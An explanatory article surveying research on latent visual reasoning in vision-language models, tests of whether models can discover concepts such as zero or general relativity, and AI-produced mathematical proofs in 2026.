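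Response time is harder to compare because a model's computing time depends on its hardware. The length of its reasoning is a possible substitute, but *11PLUS-BENCH* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.02) between length and accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A closer parallel to Cooper's experiment would be to probe an open model's internal representation of an object's orientation while the model compares two objects 120° apart. If the model rotates one object gradually, the represented angle should pass through 60°, and altering that angle should change the model's answer.

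In FlowBench, people were right 84% of the time when the move left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% of the time when it changed the answer. When the answer changed on questions about which of two objects would be nearer the camera, everyone who got it wrong gave the answer that had been right before the move. They had apparently failed to update the scene. GPT-6 Astra showed a weaker form of the same tendency. Its advantage over people was largest on questions that depended on a set distance, such as whether two objects would be within a certain number of centimetres of each other, where it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. Much of its lead therefore came from measuring better, which it could do without imagining the scene as people do.

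## Adding image-like intermediate steps to models

A vision-language model usually converts a picture into activations once and then reasons about it in words. To plan a route through a maze, it has to describe each turn, whereas many people would picture the path. Researchers have tried to give models a similar intermediate step by letting them draw with tools, generate an image partway through the reasoning, or produce a few vectors that represent an image.

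### Tools, generated images and latent tokens

With tools, the model writes a command or code that crops, enlarges or draws on the picture, then receives the result as a new image. The operation is exact, and anyone can inspect the result. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems built on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On VStarBench, which asks about small details in large photographs, a system that can zoom in scored 90.0%, compared with 76.4% for Qwen itself. But a tool can do only what its designers built in, each call takes time, and the model has to choose the right commands, which GPT-5.2 mostly failed to do when it had a program for rotating stacks of cubes.

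A model that generates images doesn't need a fixed list of tools, because it can draw the marked route or the rotated object itself, and people can still check the picture. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports that removing or distorting an intermediate image hurt one such model's performance more than removing or contradicting the intermediate text. The model's final output was also an image, though, so it may have depended on the previous image more than a written answer would. The main objection is the amount of computation required. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lantern* that generating pixels uses computation on realistic detail that may be irrelevant to the problem.

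A latent visual token is a vector that the model feeds back to itself instead of choosing a word. Choosing a word discards most of what the activations contain, while a vector could preserve shapes and positions that are hard to describe. Generating a few vectors also takes much less compute than generating an image. But a person can't tell by looking at a vector whether it shows the right route.

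### How Mirage learns to produce visual tokens

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Mental Imagery*, introduced an early system of this kind, Mirage, which adapts Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For maze problems, the training works as follows:

1. **Helper images.** The researchers draw the correct route on each map with red arrows. They do this for 1,000 problems.
2. **Reasoning text.** A larger model receives the problem, the right answer and the helper image, and writes step-by-step reasoning that refers to the image.
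3. **Alignment.** Mirage converts the helper image into one vector for each patch and averages these down to four. It then learns to produce the four vectors itself, along with the text before and after them.
4. **Relaxation.** The researchers stop comparing the vectors with the helper image. Mirage continues its text from vectors of its own, and training adjusts them in whatever way makes the correct text more likely.
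5. **Reinforcement learning.** Mirage attempts each problem several times. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the required format earns 0.1, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

In the alignment step, training reduces

*L* = *L*_visual + 0.1 *L*_text

where *L*_visual depends on the cosine of the angle between each vector and its target, and *L*_text measures errors in predicting the words.

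After training, Mirage works without helper images. It writes a marker that opens a visual step, feeds its last-layer activations back in as the next input four times, then returns to text and gives its answer.

### The reported gains

Yang and colleagues tested Mirage on two maze tasks. In one, the model predicts where a given series of moves leads, and in the other, it plans a route. Anole and MVoT are models that generate images.

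| Model | Predicting the result of moves | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 32% | 6% |
| Qwen trained on answers only | 83% | 72% |
| Qwen trained on written reasoning | 84% | 47% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 85% | 51% |
| Anole | 52% | 1% |
| MVoT | 61% | 11% |
| Mirage trained on answers only | 86% | 76% |
| Mirage trained on written reasoning | 87% | 58% |
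| The same, with reinforcement learning | 89% | 60% |

The visual tokens helped most in planning with written reasoning, where they added 11 points. But written reasoning had made planning much worse, perhaps because the larger model's explanations contained mistakes. Among models trained only on answers, the visual tokens added 4 points. On other tasks, Mirage beat the best text-only version by 1 to 3 points, such as 77% against 75% on geometry problems.

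The comparison with MVoT, which generates images, is less favourable to Mirage than it looks. Yang and colleagues retrained MVoT on 1,000 examples, while its developers had trained it on 6,846. Mirage beat MVoT's originally published score on predicting moves by only 2 points.

When the researchers gave trained models the helper images as input, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. For route planning, this is unsurprising because the helper image shows the answer. A model that could produce that image accurately would therefore already have solved the maze.

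Yang and colleagues also plotted Mirage's tokens and found that they lay close to the vectors for real images. The plot does not show that Mirage uses the tokens.

### Replacing the tokens

To test for use, researchers replace a model's tokens with something uninformative and measure how far its accuracy falls.

Li and colleagues tried this on Mirage and on Monet, a later system. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four systems, including their own LanteRn, on BLINK, a set of visual puzzles. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested two systems, RoT and DLR-SFT, on school mathematics problems. The tokens in these two systems stand for pictures of written solutions instead of scenes.

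| System and task | Its own tokens | Constant | Noise | Tokens from an unrelated problem or image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage, mazes | 77.0% | 77.2% | 76.2% | not tested | Li and colleagues |
| Monet, VStarBench | 82.7% | 83.3% | not tested | not tested | Li and colleagues |
| LVR, BLINK | 68% | 76% | 75% | 70% | Viveiros and colleagues |
| ILVR, BLINK | 63% | 61% | 62% | 59% | Viveiros and colleagues |
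| LanteRn, BLINK | 65% | 66% | 67% | 67% | Viveiros and colleagues |
| RoT, mathematics | 43% | 43% | 1% | 42% | Wei and colleagues |
| DLR-SFT, mathematics | 53% | about 53% | 52% | about 53% | Wei and colleagues |

Most of these systems evidently produce visual tokens and then answer without relying on what the tokens contain. LVR did better when zeros replaced its own tokens. It also scored 73% when the researchers ended the visual step immediately, leaving it with no tokens. DLR-SFT scored 51% without its tokens but only 1% when the researchers hid the question from the part of the process that writes the answer.

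RoT, by contrast, fails when its tokens are missing or random. But it works almost as well with tokens from a different problem, so the tokens seem to act as a signal to answer rather than as a record of the solution.

A large drop in accuracy can also be misleading. When Li and colleagues set Mirage's tokens to values near zero, its score fell from 77.0% to 35.5% because the model began to repeat itself. When Viveiros and colleagues used zeros for the tokens in an early version of Monet, its score fell from 76% to 41%. It scored 78% without the tokens, so the zeros had disrupted the model without removing anything it needed.

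Accuracy can miss some effects, since a model could become less confident without changing its answer. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (Luo, Dugad and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the probability that four systems gave to their own original answers. Removing, swapping or shuffling the visual tokens usually lowered this probability much less than doing the same to the written reasoning. The visual tokens had some effect, but most of the information that mattered was in the text.

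### Why accuracy can rise anyway

Visual tokens come with special markers that open and close the visual step. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these markers separately from the vectors between them. In each of six versions of three systems, replacing the vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. In most versions of two of the systems, the markers alone were enough to solve 78% to 100% of the problems that the model solved with visual tokens but not without them. The markers may have triggered a useful answering routine that the model learned in training.

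Some of the benefit may come from the training data. In the LanteRn study, Viveiros and colleagues trained a control version on the same problems, with ordinary text tokens in place of the vectors. After supervised training, the control scored 80% on questions similar to its training data and 60% on BLINK. Versions with the vectors scored 79% to 81% on the similar questions and 54% to 61% on BLINK. The original Qwen model scored 65% on BLINK, so neither form of training improved performance on that test.

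However, the tokens can hold information about the question that the model does not use. In *LIFE-VLR*, Lin, Shu and colleagues (2026) let a small version of LVR produce tokens from an image and a question, then hid the question before the model answered. Accuracy rose from 17.4% to 26.2% after they trained a small adapter to transform the same tokens, compared with 18.0% for an adapter trained on mismatched tokens.

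### Why models bypass their tokens

During training, a model usually sees the original image and question as well as the tokens. Luo and colleagues point out that the training objective rewards correct text regardless of where the information came from. Alignment makes the tokens resemble a helper image, but a model can achieve this without using them. Once it ignores the tokens, training has little effect on them because changing them no longer changes the answer.

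The usual helper images make this worse. Many are crops of the original picture, so they give the model no new information. Viveiros and colleagues trained one model with tokens from such crops and another with blank placeholders. Both scored 79%, even though the first model received the correct tokens during the test.

The researchers then hid the relevant part of each picture so that only the helper image showed it. Because the pictures now lacked this information, a model trained on them learned to use the tokens. It scored 75% with the correct tokens and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones.

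The next task was closer to mental rotation. The model gets pictures of a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation and has to pick the picture that shows a different shape after the same rotation. The helper image demonstrates the rotation.

| Tokens supplied during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the correct helper image | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| From another problem's helper image | 30% |
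| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |

Guessing would score 25%. The model could use good visual tokens but could not produce them. A model trained with blank placeholders scored 34%, so learning to depend on visual tokens brought no benefit in practice.

Models tend to produce nearly identical tokens for different problems. In LanteRn, the average cosine similarity between tokens for different problems was 0.98, compared with 0.60 for the correct tokens. Early errors can also build up, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Lin and colleagues found that repeating LVR's first token usually gave better answers than letting the model generate the later ones.

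More varied tokens are not enough, though. Guo and colleagues built a system whose tokens had an average similarity of only 0.68 across problems, but replacing them still made little difference. A remedy has to make the tokens informative and make the model rely on them.

### Making the tokens necessary

*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, September 2026) presents CVRR, a system that starts from the question's activations at a layer where they have already absorbed information from the image. CVRR updates these activations three times, rereading the image each time. It then discards the image, so the answer can draw only on the updated activations.

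CVRR scored 81.2% on VStarBench, while six earlier systems scored at most 39.8% when the researchers retrained them under the same restriction. CVRR's score fell to 14.0% when the researchers replaced its final activations with those from a problem with a different answer.

Some drop was inevitable because the design gives the model no other source of visual information. A better test used pairs of images with the same question. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7% when the activations came from the other image, so the answers depended on the visual content and not just the question.

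CVRR's main achievement is making the model depend on its three intermediate updates, rather than making it more accurate. Qwen scored 79.6% on VStarBench without CVRR, and 80.6% after ordinary training on the same data. CVRR scored 75.4% with the updates removed, so most of the visual processing had already happened before them. The updates mattered more for telling similar images apart, where they raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 22.7% to 52.7%.

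In October, Wei and colleagues approached the problem by training their system, CALR, to produce tokens from which a separate reader can recover the answer without seeing the question, and a text-recognition model can recover the written solution. CALR solved 63.8% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 37.8% for RoT with the same number of tokens.

Luo and colleagues followed in November with AnchorSim, which penalizes the model when its predictions with and without access to its visual tokens are too similar. Because even a harmful difference would avoid the penalty, a second copy of the model, given the right answer, guides the reasoning.

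| | Before AnchorSim training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on nine benchmarks | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| Answers that changed when the visual tokens were altered | 15% to 17% | 29% to 37% |
| Largest resulting fall in accuracy | none | 9 points |

The last two rows come from a test in which the model rewrote the rest of its reasoning after the change. AnchorSim clearly makes the tokens matter more. Luo and colleagues also report a 13.5-point gain over the original Qwen model, but 10.8 of those points came from the earlier, Mirage-style training. More than half of the total gain came from the maze benchmark. Qwen had scored 9.3% on it, and the training data included similar problems.

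LIFE-VLR, also from November, takes the tokens from earlier layers, where they match the image better, and sometimes hides the image or question during training. Lin and colleagues report higher accuracy in 51 of 54 comparisons, with gains of up to 17.35 points. These gains are broader than AnchorSim's, but accuracy alone doesn't show that the tokens' content produced them.

A simpler remedy is to put the visual step back into words. Li and colleagues trained a model called CapImagine to describe what each helper image would show, and it scored 85.9% on VStarBench, compared with 83.3% for Monet. When another model rewrote these descriptions to support a wrong answer, CapImagine's score fell to 22.5%. This test is harsher than replacing vectors with a constant, because the new text misled the model. But the descriptions clearly influenced the answer, and people can read them.

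### No test yet on unfamiliar mathematics or physics

Tests of these systems use puzzles, visual questions and familiar school subjects. CALR's mathematics problems come closest to symbolic reasoning, but they require ordinary arithmetic rather than a new set of rules. On EMMA, a benchmark of science and mathematics questions with diagrams, AnchorSim raised Qwen's score only from 24.3% to 26.0%.

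In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the model has to choose how a parabola continues, which resembles the physics problem of predicting a thrown ball's path. Monet scored 19%, 27% and 26% at three levels of difficulty, where guessing would give 25%. People scored 100%, 54% and 52%. Even this test requires only the shape of the curve, not knowledge of forces.

Mirage's training would be hard to apply to a domain that nobody understands, because someone has to draw the correct helper images first. Without the alignment step, Mirage's score on planning with written reasoning fell from 58% to 52%, which was still above the 47% for text alone. CVRR needs no helper images, but it starts from what Qwen has already learned about images.

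An invented world avoids this difficulty because a simulator can draw the helper images. Researchers could train a model on videos of objects moving under several laws, then test it on a law they had left out, such as F = mv. Each pair of test problems would have the same question and first frames, but later frames would show what happens under different laws when the push ends. If the model used its tokens to represent the motion, swapping them between the two problems should change its prediction from a block that stops to one that keeps moving. Swapping tokens between two problems with the same law should not change the prediction.

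## Discovery as a test: zero, relativity and new theorems

A model working out a hidden law from data usually already has the concepts it needs, such as force and distance. Some discoveries require a concept the discoverer has never learned. Researchers can test a model's ability to make such discoveries by leaving a known concept out of its training and seeing whether the model comes up with it.

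### A world without zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained small transformers on 10,000 arithmetic problems with two to four single digits each, such as 1 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 4. They left out every problem that contained a 0 or had 0 as its answer, then tested the models on 1,000 problems of that kind, such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

The symbol 0 did appear in the models' training, because they had to write it at the end of answers such as 10. Their position was roughly that of the Babylonians, who used a symbol for an empty place in a number long before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628. The training data contained clues to the symbol's value. In 11, 12 and 13, the last digit adds 1, 2 and 3 to ten, so in 10 it should add nothing. The answers also included −1 and 1 but nothing between them.

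Some psychologists think that language helps children form number concepts. To test this in models, Zeng and colleagues first trained one network on English web text. They had removed mathematical symbols and nearly all digits from the text and converted most numbers to words, so the network could learn the word "zero" but not how it relates to arithmetic.

None of the models learned to handle zero, with or without the language training. Two open models with a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, also failed. The researchers had given them new symbols for the digits so that they could not rely on arithmetic they had already learned.

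A few examples with zero made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, the network with language training solved more than 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 such problems it solved more than 90%. It needed 48.5% fewer examples to reach the same accuracy as the same network without language training. Language training evidently made the concept easier to learn, but the network still needed examples.

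In one training run, when the answer should have been 0, 59% of the network's wrong answers were −1 and another 12% were 1. When 0 appeared in the problem, the network seems to have given the unknown digit a typical value. It usually calculated as though 0 were a 4 or a 5, which would make 2 + 6 + 0 equal 12 or 13.

Zeng and colleagues also repeated the experiment leaving out each of the other digits in turn. The networks performed best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range and worst when it was 0 or 9. Middle digits had embeddings similar to those of more of the other digits, so the researchers suspect that the networks can fill a gap between familiar numbers but cannot go beyond their range.

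The failure on 2 + 6 + 0 is more convincing evidence than the failure on 3 − 3, because the network had written the correct answer, 8, many times. By contrast, no answer in the training data began with 0, so training taught the networks never to start an answer that way. A network could therefore represent the result of 3 − 3 correctly and still be unable to write it. Researchers could check this by fitting a linear probe to predict the values of other answers and seeing whether it gives a value near 0 for 3 − 3.

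The study shows that arithmetic training alone does not produce the concept of zero in small networks. But these models are tiny by current standards and had to answer without writing intermediate steps, so the study leaves open whether a large reasoning model could work out the concept from the same clues.

### The step from experience to axioms

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version of this test, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would try to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the proposal from a report by a team that trains models on old texts. General relativity replaced Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space and time.

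Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that current language models could not do this. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three types of inference. Induction is finding a rule that fits many observations, deduction is working out what follows from a rule, and abduction is inventing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. He thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but lack a mechanism for the kind of abduction that produced general relativity.

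He thought induction would not have been enough, because Newton's theory made almost no errors to learn from. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have gained little by rebuilding physics.

Deduction is less of an obstacle. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even have avoided one of his mistakes. By 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come close to the right equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that they did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to find the final version.

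According to Zahavy, the difficult step was finding the assumptions. In 1907, Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would not feel gravity, since anything they let go of would fall beside them. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment, just as both would land together in an airless room on Earth.

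Newton's theory explains these two cases differently. In the box, no force acts on the objects once the physicist lets go. On Earth, gravity pulls harder on the hammer, but the hammer also resists acceleration more, and the two effects cancel exactly. Einstein proposed that there is no real difference between the cases, an idea called the equivalence principle. A beam of light crossing the accelerating box would appear to bend towards the floor, so gravity must bend light too.

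Zahavy argues that Einstein arrived at this principle by simulating a physical experience, which a language model cannot do. He proposes giving AI systems world models, meaning interactive simulators. A system that only generates video may show an apple falling because apples fall in its training videos. To repeat Einstein's experiment, an AI would have to act in the simulation, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift and observing what happens inside.

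The weakness of this proposal is that the simulator would add little. It would show the hammer and the feather landing together, but physicists already knew that, and Newton's theory predicts it in both cases. Einstein's contribution was to treat the two cases, which Newton's theory kept separate, as one phenomenon. A simulator that follows Newton's laws or has learned from ordinary video would not show light bending, so it could not confirm his idea. At most, it might make the resemblance between the two cases easier to notice.

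A system could also find the same starting point in text, because physicists had written about the exact cancellation for centuries without explaining it. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could search the scientific literature for contradictions between theories. The gap he describes would then lie between finding a problem and choosing new principles to solve it.

His evidence that language models cannot cross this gap is mostly a single historical case. He also cites the networks trained on orbits, which predicted positions well but forces badly. Later studies traced much of that failure to how researchers had trained and tested the networks.

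Zahavy's history also reveals a problem with the 1911 cutoff. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could read about the step that Zahavy considers hardest. It would still have to connect gravity with curved geometry and find the equations. A test of whether a model can invent the principle would need training data that ends before late 1907.

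In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a general version of the test that also covers breakthroughs such as evolution and quantum mechanics. The AI can ask for experiments, and human experts tell it when an experiment would have been impossible at the time. Access to experiments would matter less for general relativity, which owed little to new measurements, than for quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in response to puzzling results.

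### Models trained on old texts

Several groups have trained models only on old texts. The table compares three of these models, using scores from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). The last two columns give accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions from school exams. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Tokens of text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
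|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |

Talkie is the strongest of the three, but its training text runs to 1930, well after Einstein published general relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes that text as English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. Talkie's builders can still use it to test for later inventions, and have measured, for example, how well models trained on pre-1931 text can learn to write computer programs. A program either works or doesn't, so no one has to judge whether the model has understood the idea.

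TypewriterLM's 1913 cutoff is closer to the one Hassabis suggested, but its data are poorly suited to physics. Luo and colleagues took nearly 98% of the text from a collection of Harvard library books. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. The researchers used only English text, while Einstein published mainly in German. They also discarded passages with a high proportion of symbols to remove text-recognition errors. This probably removed many equations as well.

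GPT-1900 comes closest to a test of discovery in physics. Its builder, who publishes as michaelmla, trained it further on old physics texts and then used reinforcement learning on contradictions. The model is given evidence for the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation or radioactive decay, and must explain why the physics of its time cannot account for it. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reports a physics score of 0.58 and says a later version did better.

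This task is much easier than the one Einstein faced, because the prompt supplies the anomaly. Recognizing that a theory fails is also a smaller step than replacing it. The rewards could pass on modern knowledge too, because a grader with information about photons can reward answers that come closer to describing them. The model may then learn to give such answers without discovering the idea itself.

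A related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text published before 1905. According to its model card, it was exposed to Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons but not to special relativity. It would therefore have to discover special relativity before general relativity.

### How later knowledge gets in

A cutoff date is hard to enforce. Scans of old books carry library stamps, catalogue entries and notes by modern editors. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". Modern text-recognition software based on language models also sometimes fills in damaged passages with contemporary facts. Talkie's builders used older software to avoid this.

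Some leaks come from the choice of training data. The contradiction-trained version of GPT-1900 started from a base model trained on 22 billion tokens. Another of the builder's model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard 22-billion-token base includes some text from after 1900 and presents a cleaner alternative. Some of the 0.58 score may therefore reflect physics that was already in the training data.

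Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern knowledge, because the example answers usually come from a modern model or from people alive today. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words came from a source written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the first 1,000 questions, although people checked them for modern knowledge.

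To check whether later text had leaked into the training data, Luo and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the words in descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The models trained on old texts gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, whereas the probabilities from a modern Llama model stayed fairly constant across the whole period. The cutoffs therefore mostly succeed in keeping later text out of the training data.

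However, an average over thousands of events cannot rule out a leak about one idea. Talkie correctly identified the US president of 1936. Luo and colleagues count this as a leak, though the answer may have been a guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930. In a test of relativity, a single modern preface to an old physics book could reveal the answer.

### Why a failure would prove little

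GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder school science questions, and TypewriterLM is only slightly better. Some of these questions use modern words or facts, so the scores understate the models' ability. But Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size, scored 77.4% on the easier questions and 51.6% on the harder ones. A model that struggles with school science would fail to discover general relativity whether or not language models can invent new principles.

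The builders can't easily solve this with more data, because digitized old text is limited. Luo and colleagues had to train on their whole collection more than twice. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, learned from up to 9 trillion tokens, about 35 times as many as Talkie.

A control that follows from Zahavy's argument would make a failure more informative. Researchers could give one copy of a model the physical assumptions, including the equivalence principle, and ask a second copy to find them. If the first copy derived the equations and the second never proposed the principle, the result would support Zahavy. If both failed, the model would be too weak for the test.

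### What the theorems of 2026 needed

Leading models can do research in mathematics, so their results offer another way to test Zahavy's claim. He wrote in January 2026, before most of the results discussed here, and designed his remedy for physics. He also conceded that AI can prove theorems from given axioms, so a proof counts against his claim only if it required something like a new principle.

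The invariant subspace problem is a good case because the proof is short and its sources are known. It concerns linear operators, which are rules that transform vectors while preserving addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every linear operator maps some line into itself. Such a line is an invariant subspace, a smaller space whose vectors stay inside it when the operator is applied.

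With infinitely many dimensions, there may be no such line. Take the operator that shifts a sequence one place to the right and puts a 0 in front:

(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) → (0, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

The shift operator has an invariant subspace, even though it doesn't map any line to itself. Shifting a sequence that starts with 0 gives another sequence that starts with 0, so these sequences form a smaller space that the operator maps into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the type of infinite-dimensional space used in quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

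In December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that constructs an operator with no invariant subspaces. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the construction. Claude built a sequence of operators, each extending a nilpotent operator on a finite-dimensional space, and made these spaces larger and larger. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into zero. Every operator in the sequence has invariant subspaces, but Claude proved that the operator they converge to has none.

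Mathematicians had built such counterexamples before, though not on a Hilbert space. In the 1980s, Charles Read and Per Enflo found operators without invariant subspaces on more general spaces. Claude also had a much closer model, a construction from a result OpenAI had published in October, which it read on 5 November while working on the problem. OpenAI's result concerns hyperinvariant subspaces, which must be invariant under every operator that commutes with the given one. An operator can lack these and still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so OpenAI's problem was easier. Claude had its proof by 14 November.

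The main difference lies in how the two constructions handle their building blocks. OpenAI's separates the blocks with projections that commute with the operator. A projection *P* leaves the vectors in its block unchanged and maps every other vector into the block. If *P* commutes with the operator *T*, then for any vector *x* in the block,

*Tx* = *TPx* = *PTx*

and *PTx* lies in the block. The operator therefore never leads out of the block, which makes the block an invariant subspace. That does no harm in OpenAI's problem but would ruin a counterexample to the harder one. Claude instead used copies of the same block and linked them with small perturbations.

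This goes well beyond retrieval, since copying OpenAI's construction would have failed. Claude replaced the part that would not have worked with a new device and proved that the new version works. But the problem, the definitions and the general strategy already existed, and nothing in the proof resembles the equivalence principle, which changed what physicists meant by gravity.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed the proof with three separate checking programs and found that it uses only the three standard axioms of Lean, the language in which it was formalized. This doesn't settle whether the proof contains a new concept, because mathematicians usually introduce new concepts as definitions, which need no new axioms.

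### Recombination in other proofs

An earlier result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, was closer to pure recombination. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial ones lie on a single line. Anthropic reports that Claude combined the findings of two recent papers with work by Enrico Bombieri from 2000, and raised the known minimum proportion of nontrivial zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

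The step that joined them was an inequality for the rank of a quadratic form, which is the number of independent directions in which the form is not zero. The textbook inequality of this type uses a list of numbers called eigenvalues:

rank ≥ (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

If the eigenvalues add up to 6 and their squares to 20, the rank is at least 36/20 = 1.8, so at least two eigenvalues are nonzero. Mathematicians have long known such inequalities. The discovery was that one of them could connect these results. Claude had copies of itself download 54 papers to check that nobody had made the connection before.

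In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude's help (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). This proof would be a more demanding test of whether such work needs new concepts, but mathematicians first have to understand it. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) asks whether anyone ever will.

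*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) covers a broader sample. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of problems. Xie examined 38 of the most prominent families and graded the main devices in the proofs. A device counts as new if Xie found no precedent for it, even if all its parts are classical. The table gives four examples.

| Problem | Main device in the proof | Xie's grade |
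|---|---|---|
| Whether an algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a rational solution | A program that alternates between a search and a series of finite tests | new |
| The Unique Games Conjecture, about the limits of approximate solutions to puzzles | A code with noise that rarely affects honest answers but exposes a class of simpler ones | new |
| How closely fractions can approximate π | A way of fitting polynomials with separately chosen weights | combination bordering on new |
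| A case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry | A known construction with one input held fixed while another part varies | combination |

The proof about rational solutions shows what "new" can mean here. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. One way to extend this result to fractions would be to find an equation that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. The AI's proof instead assumes that a program could decide the question for fractions. It uses this program to run a series of tests while also searching for a whole-number solution. If a solution exists, the search finds it, and if none exists, one of the tests eventually fails. This procedure would decide the question for whole numbers, which is impossible, so the program can't exist.

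This is a real change of strategy, although its parts are familiar to specialists. The same is true of many proofs in Xie's sample, which often applied an established method in a setting where nobody had used it. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that reshaped parts of geometry and number theory.

These grades are provisional. An AI system read each proof and searched for precedents, in some cases relying partly on what it already knew. Xie also found devices that OpenAI's model had rediscovered without citing earlier work, so further searching may turn up more precedents. Famous problems are overrepresented in the sample, and a system trying to solve one has little reason to develop a general theory. The lack of such theories may therefore reflect what OpenAI asked for as much as what its model can do.

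At least one of the devices works outside its original proof. Xie identified a lemma in the AI's proof that three-layer circuits need many components to compute a certain function. Combined with known methods, the lemma gives a similar result for circuits with any fixed number of layers. This form of transfer shows that the mathematics is reusable, but not whether the model represents the lemma in a way that would let the model reuse it.

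On this evidence, Zahavy's title claims too much if a "jump" includes inventing a new device for a proof. If a "jump" means choosing new principles for a whole field, these theorems didn't require one and don't show that AI can make one.

### Finding new concepts inside AlphaZero

A finished proof reveals little about how a model found it. Claude may have represented the linked blocks geometrically, or it may have tried many variations in writing until one worked. Anthropic used an unreleased model for the invariant subspace proof, so outside researchers cannot examine the model's activations.

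The nearest precedent comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only from games against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues searched its activations for concepts that chess players did not already have.

The researchers started with positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. For each position, they looked for a direction in the activations along which the preferred line scored higher than the rejected one at every move. To keep the direction simple, they used as few activations as possible. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method doesn't require a list of known concepts.

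Many such directions could be meaningless, so Schut and colleagues tested whether another player could learn from them. They collected positions in which a concept was strongly present and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on them. They kept the concept only if this version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. To select for novelty, they kept concepts that were easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games.

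Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with positions they had not seen. All four did better the second time. They learned only from examples, without names or verbal explanations for the concepts. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since there were so few players and no comparison group that studied other positions. But the study found something useful in a network's activations that people had not thought to look for, and training the weaker version directly tested transfer.

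The concepts were new strategies within the fixed rules of chess, which makes them more like Claude's linked blocks than like the equivalence principle. A similar study of mathematics looks feasible, because the method mainly needs pairs of better and worse attempts, which Lean can supply by accepting some proof attempts and rejecting others. Researchers could look in an open model for directions that separate accepted from rejected attempts, then train a weaker model on examples of each concept and test whether it can prove theorems it couldn't prove before.
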